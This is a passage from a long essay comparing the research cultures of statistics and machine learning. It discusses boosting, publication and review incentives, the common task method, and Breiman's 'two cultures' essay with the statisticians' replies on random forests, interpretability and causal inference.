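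Knowing that AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss made it possible to criticise and change the algorithm. Logistic regression normally uses the loss ln(1 + exp(−2yF)), which has its minimum at the same F but penalises bad mistakes less. For a case with yF = −3, the exponential loss is about 20 and the logistic loss about 6. A few cases with wrongly recorded outcomes can therefore dominate AdaBoost's later rounds. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed a version called LogitBoost that uses the logistic loss.

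Their account does not settle why boosting resists overfitting. The derivation concerns the best F for an unlimited population, while the algorithm works on a finite training set and can drive its estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1. Schapire and colleagues had offered an explanation closer to Vapnik's, in which extra rounds widen the margin by which the vote gets the training cases right. In 2008 David Mease and Abraham Wyner published simulations that contradicted several pieces of practical advice drawn from the statistical view, such as stopping early to avoid overfitting.

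The statistical view nevertheless had a lasting practical influence. Friedman generalised the stepwise idea to other loss functions in a method called gradient boosting, which spread well beyond statistics. The method that ranked first in Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah's comparison on the diabetes records was developed from gradient boosting.

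## What each community rewarded

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers both studied boosting, but they still built their careers on different kinds of papers. Statisticians needed journal papers, and the most respected of those papers proved a theorem about a method under stated assumptions. Machine-learning researchers needed conference papers, and a common way to get one accepted was to beat earlier methods on a shared dataset.

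### Theorems and journals

Xuming He and colleagues, reporting on a 2018 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, wrote that departments had traditionally counted papers in the field's own journals when deciding on promotion. Academic statisticians also had to produce many papers as lead author, which limited how deeply they could join large projects in other sciences. He and colleagues thought that most theory that neither came from practice nor served it did little more than lengthen a curriculum vitae.

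In 2001 William Cleveland of Bell Labs proposed that university statistics departments give 20% of their effort to theory and the rest to activities such as computing, teaching and joint work with other scientists. In "Fifty Years of Data Science" (2017), the Stanford statistician David Donoho recalled several departments whose entire work would have fitted within the 20% for theory. Peng's reply, "Thoughts on David Donoho's 'Fifty Years of Data Science'" (2017), blamed the field's bias towards mathematics for its neglect of subjects such as data cleaning, where the useful tools come from computer science. All three knew the profession well, but they wanted it to change, and they offered recollection and opinion, not counts of papers or promotions.

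The *Annals of Statistics*, the field's leading journal for theory, now has broader criteria than mathematical depth. Its *Guidelines for Associate Editors* call such depth "neither necessary nor sufficient" and tell associate editors not to reject a paper for lacking it, which suggests that some had done so. The guidelines' example of an important paper with little sophisticated mathematics is Peter Huber's 1985 article on projection pursuit, a method for viewing complicated data that Friedman and Tukey introduced in 1974.

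### How long an answer takes

Statisticians have complained about slow reviewing for at least 25 years, mostly without good data. *Review Times in Statistical Journals* (Carroll, 2001) argued from limited figures that reviews took far too long for the field to keep up with science. The profession had so little data on its own reviewing that Carroll said statisticians "do not appear to believe in statistics".

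A year later Wasserman wrote to the bulletin of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics that physicists waited days or weeks for reviews, while statisticians waited months or years. The co-editors of the *Annals* called the comparison misleading. Tong (2003), in *Letters to the Editor*, answered with figures from the *Physical Review*. For regular articles published in 2002, the median time from receipt to acceptance ranged from 64 to 131 days across the journal's sections. Physics was slower than Wasserman had thought, but Tong had no matching figures for statistics.

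Statisticians continued to complain about peer review. *A World Without Referees* (Wasserman, 2012) likened it to a priesthood or a guild. *Transforming Our Culture of Peer Review* (Davidian, 2013), written when Davidian was president of the American Statistical Association, called reviewing at most statistics journals too slow and too critical, and reported that it had driven some statisticians to publish elsewhere. The *Annals* editors admit in their guidelines that some authors have waited more than nine months for a rejection. They now aim to reject unsuitable papers within three months and to have a recommendation on the others by about the fourth month.

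Some journals answer faster, so the delays come from how particular journals operate and are not inevitable in journal publishing. Fujisawa reported that the *Annals of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics*, based in Tokyo, gave about 60% of the 224 papers it received between July 2019 and June 2020 a first decision within a month, and 90% within five months. Most of those decisions were rejections, which take less time than a full review. According to *INFORMS Journal on Data Science Review Time and Special Issues* (2026), that journal, run by the American society for operations research, took a median of 67 days on the 2025 submissions that it had sent to reviewers and already decided.

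Machine-learning conferences set a single deadline for short papers, give reviewers a few weeks to read them, and announce all decisions together. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, now known as NeurIPS, had a 2025 deadline of 15 May and announced its decisions on 18 September. That is about 18 weeks, no faster than the *Annals* target for a first report. But the conference's decision is final, and a rejected paper can be submitted to another conference soon afterwards. A journal's first response is usually, at best, a request for revisions, which begins another round.

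The conferences also handle far more papers. By the organisers' count, NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 25%. Fujisawa's journal accepted 22 papers in one year. The audit *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* counted 5,784 submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that started in 2022. Despite the difference in volume, the acceptance rate at NeurIPS was a little lower than that of the statistics journal Biometrics, which its *Journal Statistics* put at about 28%.

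O'Connor's blog post *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* cites the machine-learning researcher John Langford on what he called the "Stats Handicap". Langford argued that because statistics students publish in slow journals, they apply for jobs with fewer papers than computer scientists and less experience of a research community. O'Connor suspected that conferences also improve teaching, since they reward people who present well.

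Neither claim came with numbers. A year later O'Connor withdrew much of the post, concluding that statistics was "the real deal" but had bad marketing. Readers added other explanations. One reader, who had known computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, thought their grants were large partly because the money paid salaries and bought them out of teaching. A second, familiar with a computing conference outside machine learning, complained that yearly deadlines encourage easy work.

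### The common task method

Reviewers can judge thousands of papers in a few weeks only if they have some quick way to compare them. In much of machine learning, that comparison comes from the common task method. It works in four steps, which speech recognition illustrates:

1. An organiser defines the task and publishes training data, such as recorded sentences with correct transcripts.
2. The organiser keeps further recordings and their transcripts hidden as a test set.
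3. Anyone who enrols can build a system by any means and submit it, or its output on the hidden recordings.
4. A computer scores every entry by the same rule, and the organiser publishes the results. Competitors study what worked and try again.

Speech recognition systems are usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "show me flights to Boston" and the system wrote "show flights to Austin", it dropped one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The referee can compute this score without a data model of speech or any opinion about a competitor's theory. The hidden test set also protects the score from overfitting, at least for competitors who do not submit repeatedly.

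The method came out of a funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit", because researchers admired theories of language more than measured performance. Government funding then collapsed. DARPA supported work on speech until the mid-1970s, then largely stopped for about ten years. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne of DARPA with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and believe no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. DARPA funded competing teams, and a government standards laboratory, now called NIST, held the test data and scored the results.

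Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the earlier period as one of "patient money". DARPA had asked for no fixed results, and researchers showed small demonstrations, which succeeded if they astonished an audience. One interviewee thought the demand for numbers became stricter after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001. Others gave different reasons, such as the arrival of methods from statistics and machine learning, or the difficulty of tracking progress once the community had grown too large for everyone to know one another.

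These are memories of decades-old events, but they agree with the other histories that funders pushed speech and language research towards scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the claim to AI as a whole, arguing that DARPA had the authority and money to make the method a norm. For machine learning in general, DARPA's influence is harder to separate from that of Aha's public datasets at Irvine. Those datasets also had no part that was hidden from researchers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to reuse. The benchmarks mostly worked, even though the usual statistical argument implies that this reuse should have made the scores worthless.

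### Donoho's "secret sauce"

In "Fifty Years of Data Science", Donoho argued that Breiman's 2001 essay had missed the main reason for machine learning's success. Breiman had urged statisticians to take prediction seriously, but Donoho thought the "secret sauce" was prediction combined with the common task method. Under this method, many people try to improve the same score, which also settles disputes over who has improved it. Competitors need computing skills but, in principle, no mathematics.

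Donoho drew on the linguist Mark Liberman's experience of many such contests, in which error rates tended to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off. If the rate starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year, it reaches about 14% after ten years. Most of the gain came from many small improvements, and researchers might celebrate a single percentage point. Donoho could not recall a major statistics conference featuring the contest method, and he thought it was the idea most lacking from statisticians' training.

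The main evidence for the method is that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that had used it systematically. A statistician would look for a common cause behind this association. Contests require correct answers that can be collected cheaply, and so do programs that learn from examples. Success and contests would therefore tend to appear together even if contests added little. The steady improvement from year to year is better evidence, though computers were also getting faster.

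Donoho's most famous example is the $1 million prize Netflix offered for better predictions of customers' choice of films. The winning team in 2009 included Bob Bell, a statistician at AT&T, but Netflix never used the winning algorithm.

### Sharing, speed and a Nobel Prize

Donoho later came to think that contests were only one of three ingredients of rapid progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he argued that research speeds up sharply when a field shares data, shares code that anyone can rerun, and sets challenges with a public score. When all three are available online with almost no effort, a researcher can reproduce another team's result within minutes and start changing it. Donoho called this condition "frictionless reproducibility" and credited it for the recent progress in AI.

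The paper describes what happens when shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge can check one another's work, but they lack a common goal to focus on. The Netflix contest had data and a score but did not require teams to share code, so outsiders could not build directly on the entries. In clinical medicine, researchers may publish their task and algorithm while keeping patients' records private.

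Donoho suggested that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same practices and similar investment might have carried some other method to comparable results. Nobody can test this directly, but his own example of protein structure prediction is some evidence against it. Researchers in that field have run a contest called CASP since 1994, and by Donoho's account it has followed all three practices rigorously. Progress was gradual until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered with deep learning and far more computing power. The companies with the strongest language models have also kept much of their code and training data private in recent years, and progress has continued. Open sharing probably sped up the research they built on, but it does not seem necessary at every stage.

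Easy sharing can also spread a method for the wrong reasons. Donoho watched biologists who study gene activity in single cells adopt the software package Seurat. One collaborator first asked whether the tool could be trusted, and within a few meetings was insisting that nobody would take them seriously without it. Donoho examined the alternatives and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to use and made attractive plots, and that almost nothing else had mattered.

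*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists sixteen discussions the journal printed with the paper. Lorena Barba titled hers "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asked in her title whether the approach can spread beyond machine learning.

In 2026, at a statistics conference in Guiyang, China, Donoho proposed a separate Nobel Prize for data science. *Behind the AI Boom, Statistics Plays an Important Role*, a Chinese newspaper report (Xiao and He, 2026), traces his argument to the dispute over the 2024 prizes. The physics prize went to work on neural networks, and half the chemistry prize went to two DeepMind researchers for predicting protein structures. Donoho argues that the old sequence of theory, experiment and verification has given way to public datasets, competition on leaderboards and collaboration across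 a community. A Nobel Prize goes to at most three people, so it suits a shared practice badly, but it might suit organisers such as John Moult, whom Donoho praised in 2023. Moult helped to run CASP from its beginning and was not among the 2024 laureates.

### What theorems and scores leave out

A theorem remains true as long as its assumptions hold. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, still holds, while the best error rate on Highleyman's punch cards is only of historical interest. Slow review gives referees time to check a proof and ask for more. The drawback is that authors choose problems tidy enough to allow a proof.

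A benchmark score rewards whatever works, including methods nobody can yet explain, and gives researchers little reason to work on anything it doesn't measure. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarks with peer review and citation, through which a field slowly reaches agreement while weighing several values at once. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) drew on interviews and publication data to argue that benchmarking produced great achievements but also narrowed AI research to ever-larger deep networks, and away from goals such as explaining a model's decisions and saving energy. They reason that if only a record score wins a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly.

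*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's observation that boosting, support vector machines and several Bayesian approaches faded from AI research after about 2014. They partly blame benchmarks that suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing. The decline is documented, but this explanation is only plausible, since deep networks were also much better at images and speech. Boosting remained useful, as the comparison on the diabetes records showed.

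Machine learning also rewards theorems. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas most, criticises reviewers for rewarding either small gains on a leaderboard or intricate guarantees in idealised settings. The second criticism is similar to the one Tukey made of statistics.

### Where there is no answer to score against

Statisticians' habits make most sense where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody holds the correct answers. A clinical trial has no hidden test set, so a contest to analyse one would need another way to score entries. An obvious choice, the strength of the evidence for the drug, would reward chance findings. Suppose twenty teams analyse a trial of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" effect by accident. If their analyses were independent, the chance that at least one team finds an effect would be 1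 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Because the teams analyse the same patients, the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Statisticians who run trials therefore fix the main analysis before they see the results.

Official figures raise the same difficulty, because a statistical office never learns the true unemployment rate. If it finds 5% unemployment in a simple random sample of 10,000 people, it can still report a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The margin follows from the random selection, which the office controls. With this margin, a government can use the figure without waiting for someone to check it.

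He and colleagues similarly defended the field's record, writing that much of the enthusiasm for deep learning rested on speculation about the future, whereas statistics had already delivered solid achievements, some of which reshaped life on earth through public health and agriculture. Events since 2019 have made the first claim outdated, but the second still holds. At the Guiyang conference, Wang Zhaojun of Nankai University argued more narrowly that, in medicine and financial risk control, statistics provides conclusions people can interpret and lets them limit errors.

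Contests can cover some of this if the organisers simulate the data. Stephen Ruberg and colleagues, with support from the drug company Eli Lilly, ran a challenge on finding which patients in a trial respond differently to a treatment. They simulated the patients, so they knew the true subgroups and could score the answers. More than 100 competitors entered for prizes of $30,000 and $15,000. But to simulate patients, the organisers had to specify a data model, a random process that generates them. The scores are a guide to real trials only as far as that model resembles real patients.

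## Leo Breiman's 2001 attack on data modelling and the replies

In his 2001 essay, Breiman argued that statisticians used data models almost everywhere, including many places where a test set would have served them better. *Statistical Science* printed the essay with comments from four other statisticians and Breiman's reply, and both fields have argued over it since.

### Thirteen years as a consultant

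Breiman spent seven years as an academic probabilist, resigned, and worked for thirteen years as a freelance consultant before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. Two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency shaped his views.

The first project was to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, so that smog alerts could go out earlier. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He used the first five years for fitting and the last two for testing. He ran large linear regressions, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and products of the rest, and pruned again. The final predictor raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

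The second problem was to tell whether a chemical compound contained chlorine, because many toxic compounds contain chlorine or related elements. Breiman worked from the compound's mass spectrum, an inexpensive record of the weights of the fragments its molecules break into. Spectra vary in length, which made it hard to apply the methods descended from Fisher's work on irises. Breiman used chemists' knowledge of the traces chlorine leaves to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions that could be answered for a spectrum of any length, and grew a decision tree from 25,000 compounds. The tree was right 95% of the time on 5,000 other compounds, both for those with chlorine and for those without.

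When Breiman described the tree method to a friend who was a prominent Berkeley statistician, the friend first asked what the model for the data was. After Breiman returned to the university, he found that every article in the *Annals of Statistics* began by assuming such a model.

### Nature's black box

Breiman described nature as a black box that takes inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and produces an outcome. Data modellers assume a formula for what happens inside the box and check its fit with yes-or-no tests. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and check only the predictions. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and 2% in the algorithmic one, without giving a source. Bradley Efron of Stanford replied that the prediction culture there, at least, was a lot bigger than 2%.

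Breiman's main criticism was that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model, and apply to nature only as far as the model resembles it. He described a study of sex discrimination in a university's salaries, in which the analyst fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analyst had concentrated on the model and neglected the problem. He asked whether the data could show if there was discrimination, and whether inference made sense when the sample was the entire faculty.

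Breiman thought statisticians' methods for checking a model's fit were weak. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relationship, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Analysts also plot residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values, but Cleveland, who did much to develop that technique, admitted at a 1993 seminar that it could not reveal a poor fit with more than four or five inputs. Breiman wanted to judge data models, like any other models, by how well they predict cases not used to fit them.

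### Many good models

Breiman drew three lessons from machine learning. He named the first after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. Suppose an analyst wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three five-variable equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. Three researchers could therefore publish about equally accurate models and disagree almost completely about which variables matter.

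The Rashomon effect also occurs with algorithmic models. When Breiman removed 2 or 3% of the training cases at random, he could get a very different decision tree with nearly the same test error. He also fitted a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. The effect therefore counts against treating any single accurate model as a description of nature, whichever culture produced it.

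In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), D'Amour reported that the effect is even stronger in large neural networks. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained several copies of image, language and medical systems, which usually differed only in their random starting weights. The copies scored almost equally well on the test set. On stress tests, such as pixelated images or scans from a different type of camera, their scores varied much more, sometimes ten times as much. Breiman's remedy was to average many models. D'Amour found that this often helps, but that the average can do worse on a stress test than the best single copy.

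### How a random forest works

The second lesson was that accuracy conflicts with simplicity. Breiman called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. His main evidence was the random forest, a method he had just developed. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, gives the usual recipe:

1. From the n training cases, draw n at random with replacement. Some cases come up more than once, and each has a chance of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37%, of not coming up at all.
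2. Grow a decision tree on this sample. At each split, consider only a few variables chosen at random, typically about the square root of the total number, and use the best of them.
3. Repeat this for 100 to 1,000 trees. Send a new case down every tree, and predict the class that gets the most votes.

A single large tree has low bias but high variance, as Breiman saw when he removed a few cases. Averaging reduces the variance, but only the part that the trees do not share. For predictions of a number, if each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

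ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

If each of 500 trees makes predictions with variance σ² = 1 and the correlation between trees is 0.6, the variance of their average is about 0.60, and growing more trees will not lower it noticeably. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance is about 0.20. The random choice of variables makes each tree slightly worse but lowers the correlation.

Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the forests had lower error on all ten. Error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for letter recognition and from 17.1% to 6.2% for handwritten digits. On four datasets from the StatLog project, forests always ranked first, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3.

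Nobody could interpret a forest the way they could a single tree. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, and one of them immediately recognised the slow district in the tree. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

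### More variables than patients

The third lesson was about what the mathematician Richard Bellman had called the curse of dimensionality. The standard advice was to keep the number of variables small, but Breiman argued that adding variables can help because each may hold a little information. Multiplying up to four of 30 measurements together, with repeats allowed, gives more than 46,000 features. A support vector machine can then look for the widest gap between the classes in that larger space. On the handwritten digits, a support vector machine using features of this kind separated the training cases perfectly and had a test error of 4.1%, compared with 6.2% for the forest.

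Breiman cited a bound by Vapnik, which does not include the number of features, to explain why this need not overfit. The expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors, the training cases closest to the boundary, divided by one less than the number of training cases. With 1,001 training cases and an expected 50 support vectors, the bound is 5%.

David Cox, the Oxford statistician whose model is the standard tool for survival data, was uneasy about perfect separation. He wrote that mainstream statisticians regard it as insecure, because they think it unlikely in advance and expect the boundary to be unstable. Adding squares and pairwise products to 19 measurements gives up to 209 features. When there are more features than patients, as with 209 features and 155 patients, a flat boundary can generally separate any two groups, even groups formed by tossing coins, so perfect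 separation proves nothing by itself. Cox accepted that the question was ultimately empirical, and the test error on the handwritten digits favoured Breiman's view. The same question later arose on a far larger scale with deep networks that fit their training data exactly.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's best-known example uses 19 measurements on each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 32/155, or 20.6%. Breiman left out a random tenth of the patients, fitted each model to the rest, counted the errors on that tenth, and averaged over 100 repetitions. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and the random forest 12.3%.

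He then used the forest to find out which measurements mattered. Each tree is built without about 37% of the patients. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among these left-out patients and ran them through the tree again. If the tree relies on that variable, it now makes more errors. A variable's importance is the percentage increase in errors over the whole forest.

Variables 12 and 17 stood out. A forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two were highly correlated, so either could stand in for the other. In the logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors. A logistic regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

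Peter Gregory, a Stanford doctor, had earlier picked variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. When Persi Diaconis and Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four appeared in more than 60% of them. Breiman thought this was because variables 12 and 17 had split the appearances between them. Efron replied that one or the other of the pair appeared in 60% of the samples, only slightly more than the 59% for variable 19 alone.

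Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, also question the importance measure, because shuffling one variable breaks its connection with the others. In the hepatitis data, shuffling can give a patient a value of variable 12 that never occurs with that patient's value of variable 17, so the tree has to predict the outcome for a kind of patient absent from its training data. In their studies, this tended to inflate the importance of correlated variables, and they recommend against using the measure. Breiman's forests with a single variable are better evidence, because he refitted the model each time.

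### Eight patients

Logistic regression misclassified about 27 of the 155 patients (17.4%) and the forest about 19 (12.3%), a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The standard errors of the two rates are 3.0 and 2.6 points respectively. If the rates came from separate groups of patients, the standard error of the gap would be 4.0 points, and a gap of 5.1 would be unremarkable.

However, Breiman tested both methods on the same patients, so the comparison depends on the patients whom only one method classified correctly. Suppose the forest corrected eight of the logistic regression's mistakes and made no new ones. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. If the forest instead corrected fourteen mistakes and made six new ones, the probability would be about 12%. Breiman did not report the split. Repeating the division 100 times averages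 out the effect of how he divided the patients, but not the effect of which 155 people were in the study.

Efron's comment included the rule "New methods always look better than old ones." He thought an honest comparison very difficult, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into the old method than the new one. Breiman's own figures show a sign of this. In the hepatitis example, logistic regression had an error rate of 15.7% with variable 12 alone, lower than with all 19 variables. This cuts the forest's lead to about five patients. The 15.7% is probably slightly too low, since Breiman chose the variable after analysing the same patients. The comparison on ten datasets is much stronger evidence for forests than the hepatitis example.

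Efron's second rule was that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He wrote that checking the efficiency of a logistic regression is easy, but analysing the limits of a support vector machine is hard. Breiman answered that he had gone to his first NIPS conference in 1992 as a sceptic about neural networks and left convinced, because their test-set accuracy was better than anything he had seen. He agreed that more theory was needed. Mentch and Hooker describe how slowly it came over the next two decades, as statisticians proved, mostly for modified versions of the method, that a random forest's predictions follow a bell curve in large samples. The curve is not necessarily centred on the true value, so a standard error does not automatically give a valid confidence interval.

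### Predicting under new conditions

Cox also preferred to start an analysis with a question or a scientific hypothesis, whereas Breiman started with data. Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be best for short-term economic forecasts or for predicting floods in real time. But many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data. Cox's examples, for which no test set exists, were the course of Britain's epidemic of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth.

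Breiman agreed that in these cases it was reasonable to combine a model with scientific common sense, but he thought Cox was wrong to treat them as typical. Astronomers had records of two billion objects and geneticists were measuring thousands of genes at once, and he thought it untenable to begin with a formal model in such problems.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at Fair, Isaac, an American company that sells credit scores, mostly sided with Breiman. But he warned that a test set is usually a random sample of current customers, while a credit score has to work on future ones. His company rebuilt some core products every 18 to 24 months. He also gave a reassuring example, a logistic regression he had fitted with 162 coefficients, only one of them statistically significant. It beat a smaller conventional scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later.

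Efron later reported a less reassuring result. He trained a random forest on the activity of 6,033 genes to tell 52 men with prostate cancer from 50 without it. When he split the men at random into training and test halves, the forest misclassified one of the 51 men in the test half. When he trained it on the men with the lowest identity numbers and tested it on the rest, it misclassified 12. Efron suspected that laboratory methods had drifted during the study, though he could not confirm that the identity numbers followed the order of collection. He wrote that he would worry about recommending the prediction rule to a friend.

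### Must an accurate model be complicated?

Hoadley disputed the Occam dilemma from experience. His company's clients, and sometimes regulators, insisted on models they could understand, so the company used a small tree to divide customers into 10 to 20 groups and gave each group its own scorecard, which adds up points for the customer's characteristics. Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem", under which Breiman could always build a forest that beat the company's best scorecard, and the company could then build a scorecard that beat the forest. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

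Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's first lesson, that many different models can be about equally accurate, undermines his second, that accuracy and simplicity conflict. A model counts as good here if its error is close to the lowest achievable. If all models within some distance of a good complicated model are also good, and every complicated model has a simple one within that distance, then at least one simple model is good. Rudin expects the first condition to hold when outcomes are noisy, because noise makes many different models perform about equally well. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, and neither boosting nor support vector machines improved on logistic regression.

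Breiman's table partly supports this. Letter recognition involves little noise, since it is nearly always clear which letter an image shows, and the forest's error was almost three quarters lower than the single tree's. On a dataset of 768 people tested for diabetes, where the measurements leave much uncertainty about who has the disease, the forest's error was 24.2% and the single tree's 25.3%. Boosting also beat logistic regression only narrowly on the hospital readmission records. The gap was wider on the hepatitis data, which are also noisy, but that result rests on few patients.

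Rudin adds that Breiman judged simple models by the ones available to him. Breiman's program for growing trees chose one question at a time and never searched for the best tree overall, which computers could not do in 1984. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin also claims that neural networks have made no headway on noisy problems because they can't. Her argument shows when a good simple model must exist, but it does not rule out a complicated model that finds signal other models miss.

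### Did Breiman describe statisticians fairly?

Cox called Breiman's picture of statistics a caricature, but one with enough truth to be thought-provoking. He argued that good analysts do not apply standard models mechanically, and that journal articles illustrating a technique are poor evidence of how such analysts work. Breiman replied that people running standard software packages do most analyses, and estimated that they outnumbered careful modellers of Cox's kind by 100 to 1 or more. Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University, the fourth commentator, welcomed the essay but thought statistics had many cultures, not just two.

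In 2021 the journal *Observational Studies* reprinted Breiman's essay to mark twenty years since its publication, and statisticians discussed it again. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, says that Breiman held data models to a standard nobody can meet. Breiman used the word "mechanism" 14 times, as though a model had to describe how nature produced the data. Kass and many others treat a model as an approximation made for a purpose, and then look for where it fails.

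Kass's example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, the 1780s essays that argued for the US Constitution. Historians disputed whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace modelled how often each man used 165 chosen words, knowing that the model was not exactly right. They checked the effects of individual words, correlation between words and errors in the data. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten papers and strongly for the other two. Kass also finds Breiman's preferred check "staggeringly strange" in most sciences, because it assumes that future data will resemble the test set statistically. Cox raised a similar objection in 2001.

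Another complaint concerned Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown parameters and updates it with data. Breiman counted Bayesians among the data modellers and thought their models were becoming cumbersome. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, thinks Breiman misunderstood the Bayesian approach. Bayesian methods don't need the fitted model to be true, and Gelman regards them as a way to make predictions while controlling overfitting, which is what Breiman wanted.

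In the four-patient drug trial from earlier, suppose the analyst expects the effects of such drugs to follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1. The average of the four responses also has variance 1, so Bayes's rule gives half the average as the best estimate. This is the same shrinkage that lowered the expected error before, and here the analyst's expectations determine the multiplier.

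In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen, who had written CART with Breiman, also thought him unfair to Bayesians and preferred Cox's habit of starting from a question. But he thought Breiman's criticism was right for survival data, because he considered predicting how long the next patient will live far more important than testing hypotheses about past patients.

### Efron concedes

In 2001 Efron wrote that Breiman's essay looked, at first and second glance, like an argument against parsimony and scientific insight. By 2020 he thought Breiman had been "more prescient than me". Prediction algorithms had become the center of attention in statistics, much as Breiman had suggested. Efron had doubted Breiman's claim that more variables mean more information, and now called it an especially accurate forecast of the deep-learning era. He conceded the point about prediction but still thought the algorithms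 needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely, partly because predicting an outcome is easier than identifying which variables matter.

Others disagreed about whether the two cultures had come closer. Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020) wrote in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* that the division had grown steadily, especially since the arrival of deep learning. He and Wang (2021) emphasised positive changes in *Comments on "Two Cultures"* and were optimistic about the profession. Yet the workshop report by He and colleagues had quoted Breiman's abstract at length to argue that the culture needed to change faster.

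Mentch and Hooker offer more concrete evidence of change. Most young statisticians applying for university posts now list machine learning as a research interest, and statistics papers commonly report test error, which Breiman had found to be rare. Mentch and Hooker accept "Breiman won" as a simplistic summary, but think the progress came from analysing algorithms with traditional statistical tools. They also think Breiman's division was never as sharp as he made it. To assume that an outcome equals some unknown function of the inputs plus noise is already to use a data model, and a random forest is one way to estimate that function. By this account, Breiman was really objecting to the habit of assuming a simple formula with a few parameters.

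### What neither culture assumes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) writes in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that he first read the essay as separating descriptions of data from models of what causes what. On rereading it, he decided that both of Breiman's cultures describe data, one with readable models and the other with unreadable ones. Neither kind of model can predict the effect of an intervention. In the hepatitis data, shuffling variable 12 shows how much the forest's predictions depend on it, but not whether a treatment that changed variable 12 would save anyone. Answering that question takes an experiment, or assumptions about causes that the data do not supply.

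Pearl nevertheless thought that time had justified Breiman's case for prediction. Once an analyst has used a causal model to decide what to estimate and which biases to remove, a black box can do the prediction.

Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, tested a version of that plan. They titled their first section "Breiman was right", but argued that accurate prediction is no longer enough. They simulated people whose characteristics influenced both their outcome and their chance of receiving a treatment, so the treatment's true average effect was known. They used random forests to estimate the two relationships, then combined them with a standard formula to estimate the effect and its 95% confidence interval.

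With 2 characteristics and 6,000 people, the intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time, about as often as they should. With 20 characteristics, the figure fell from 57% for 1,000 people to 33% for 6,000. In a second simulation, with 200 characteristics, it fell from 18.5% to 0.1% over the same increase in sample size. The larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, and Bradic and Zhu could not say why. Two simulated designs do not show how often this happens with real data. In the second, the true outcome was also a plain weighted sum of two characteristics, which suits linear regression much better than a forest.

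## Using prediction algorithms inside statistical inference

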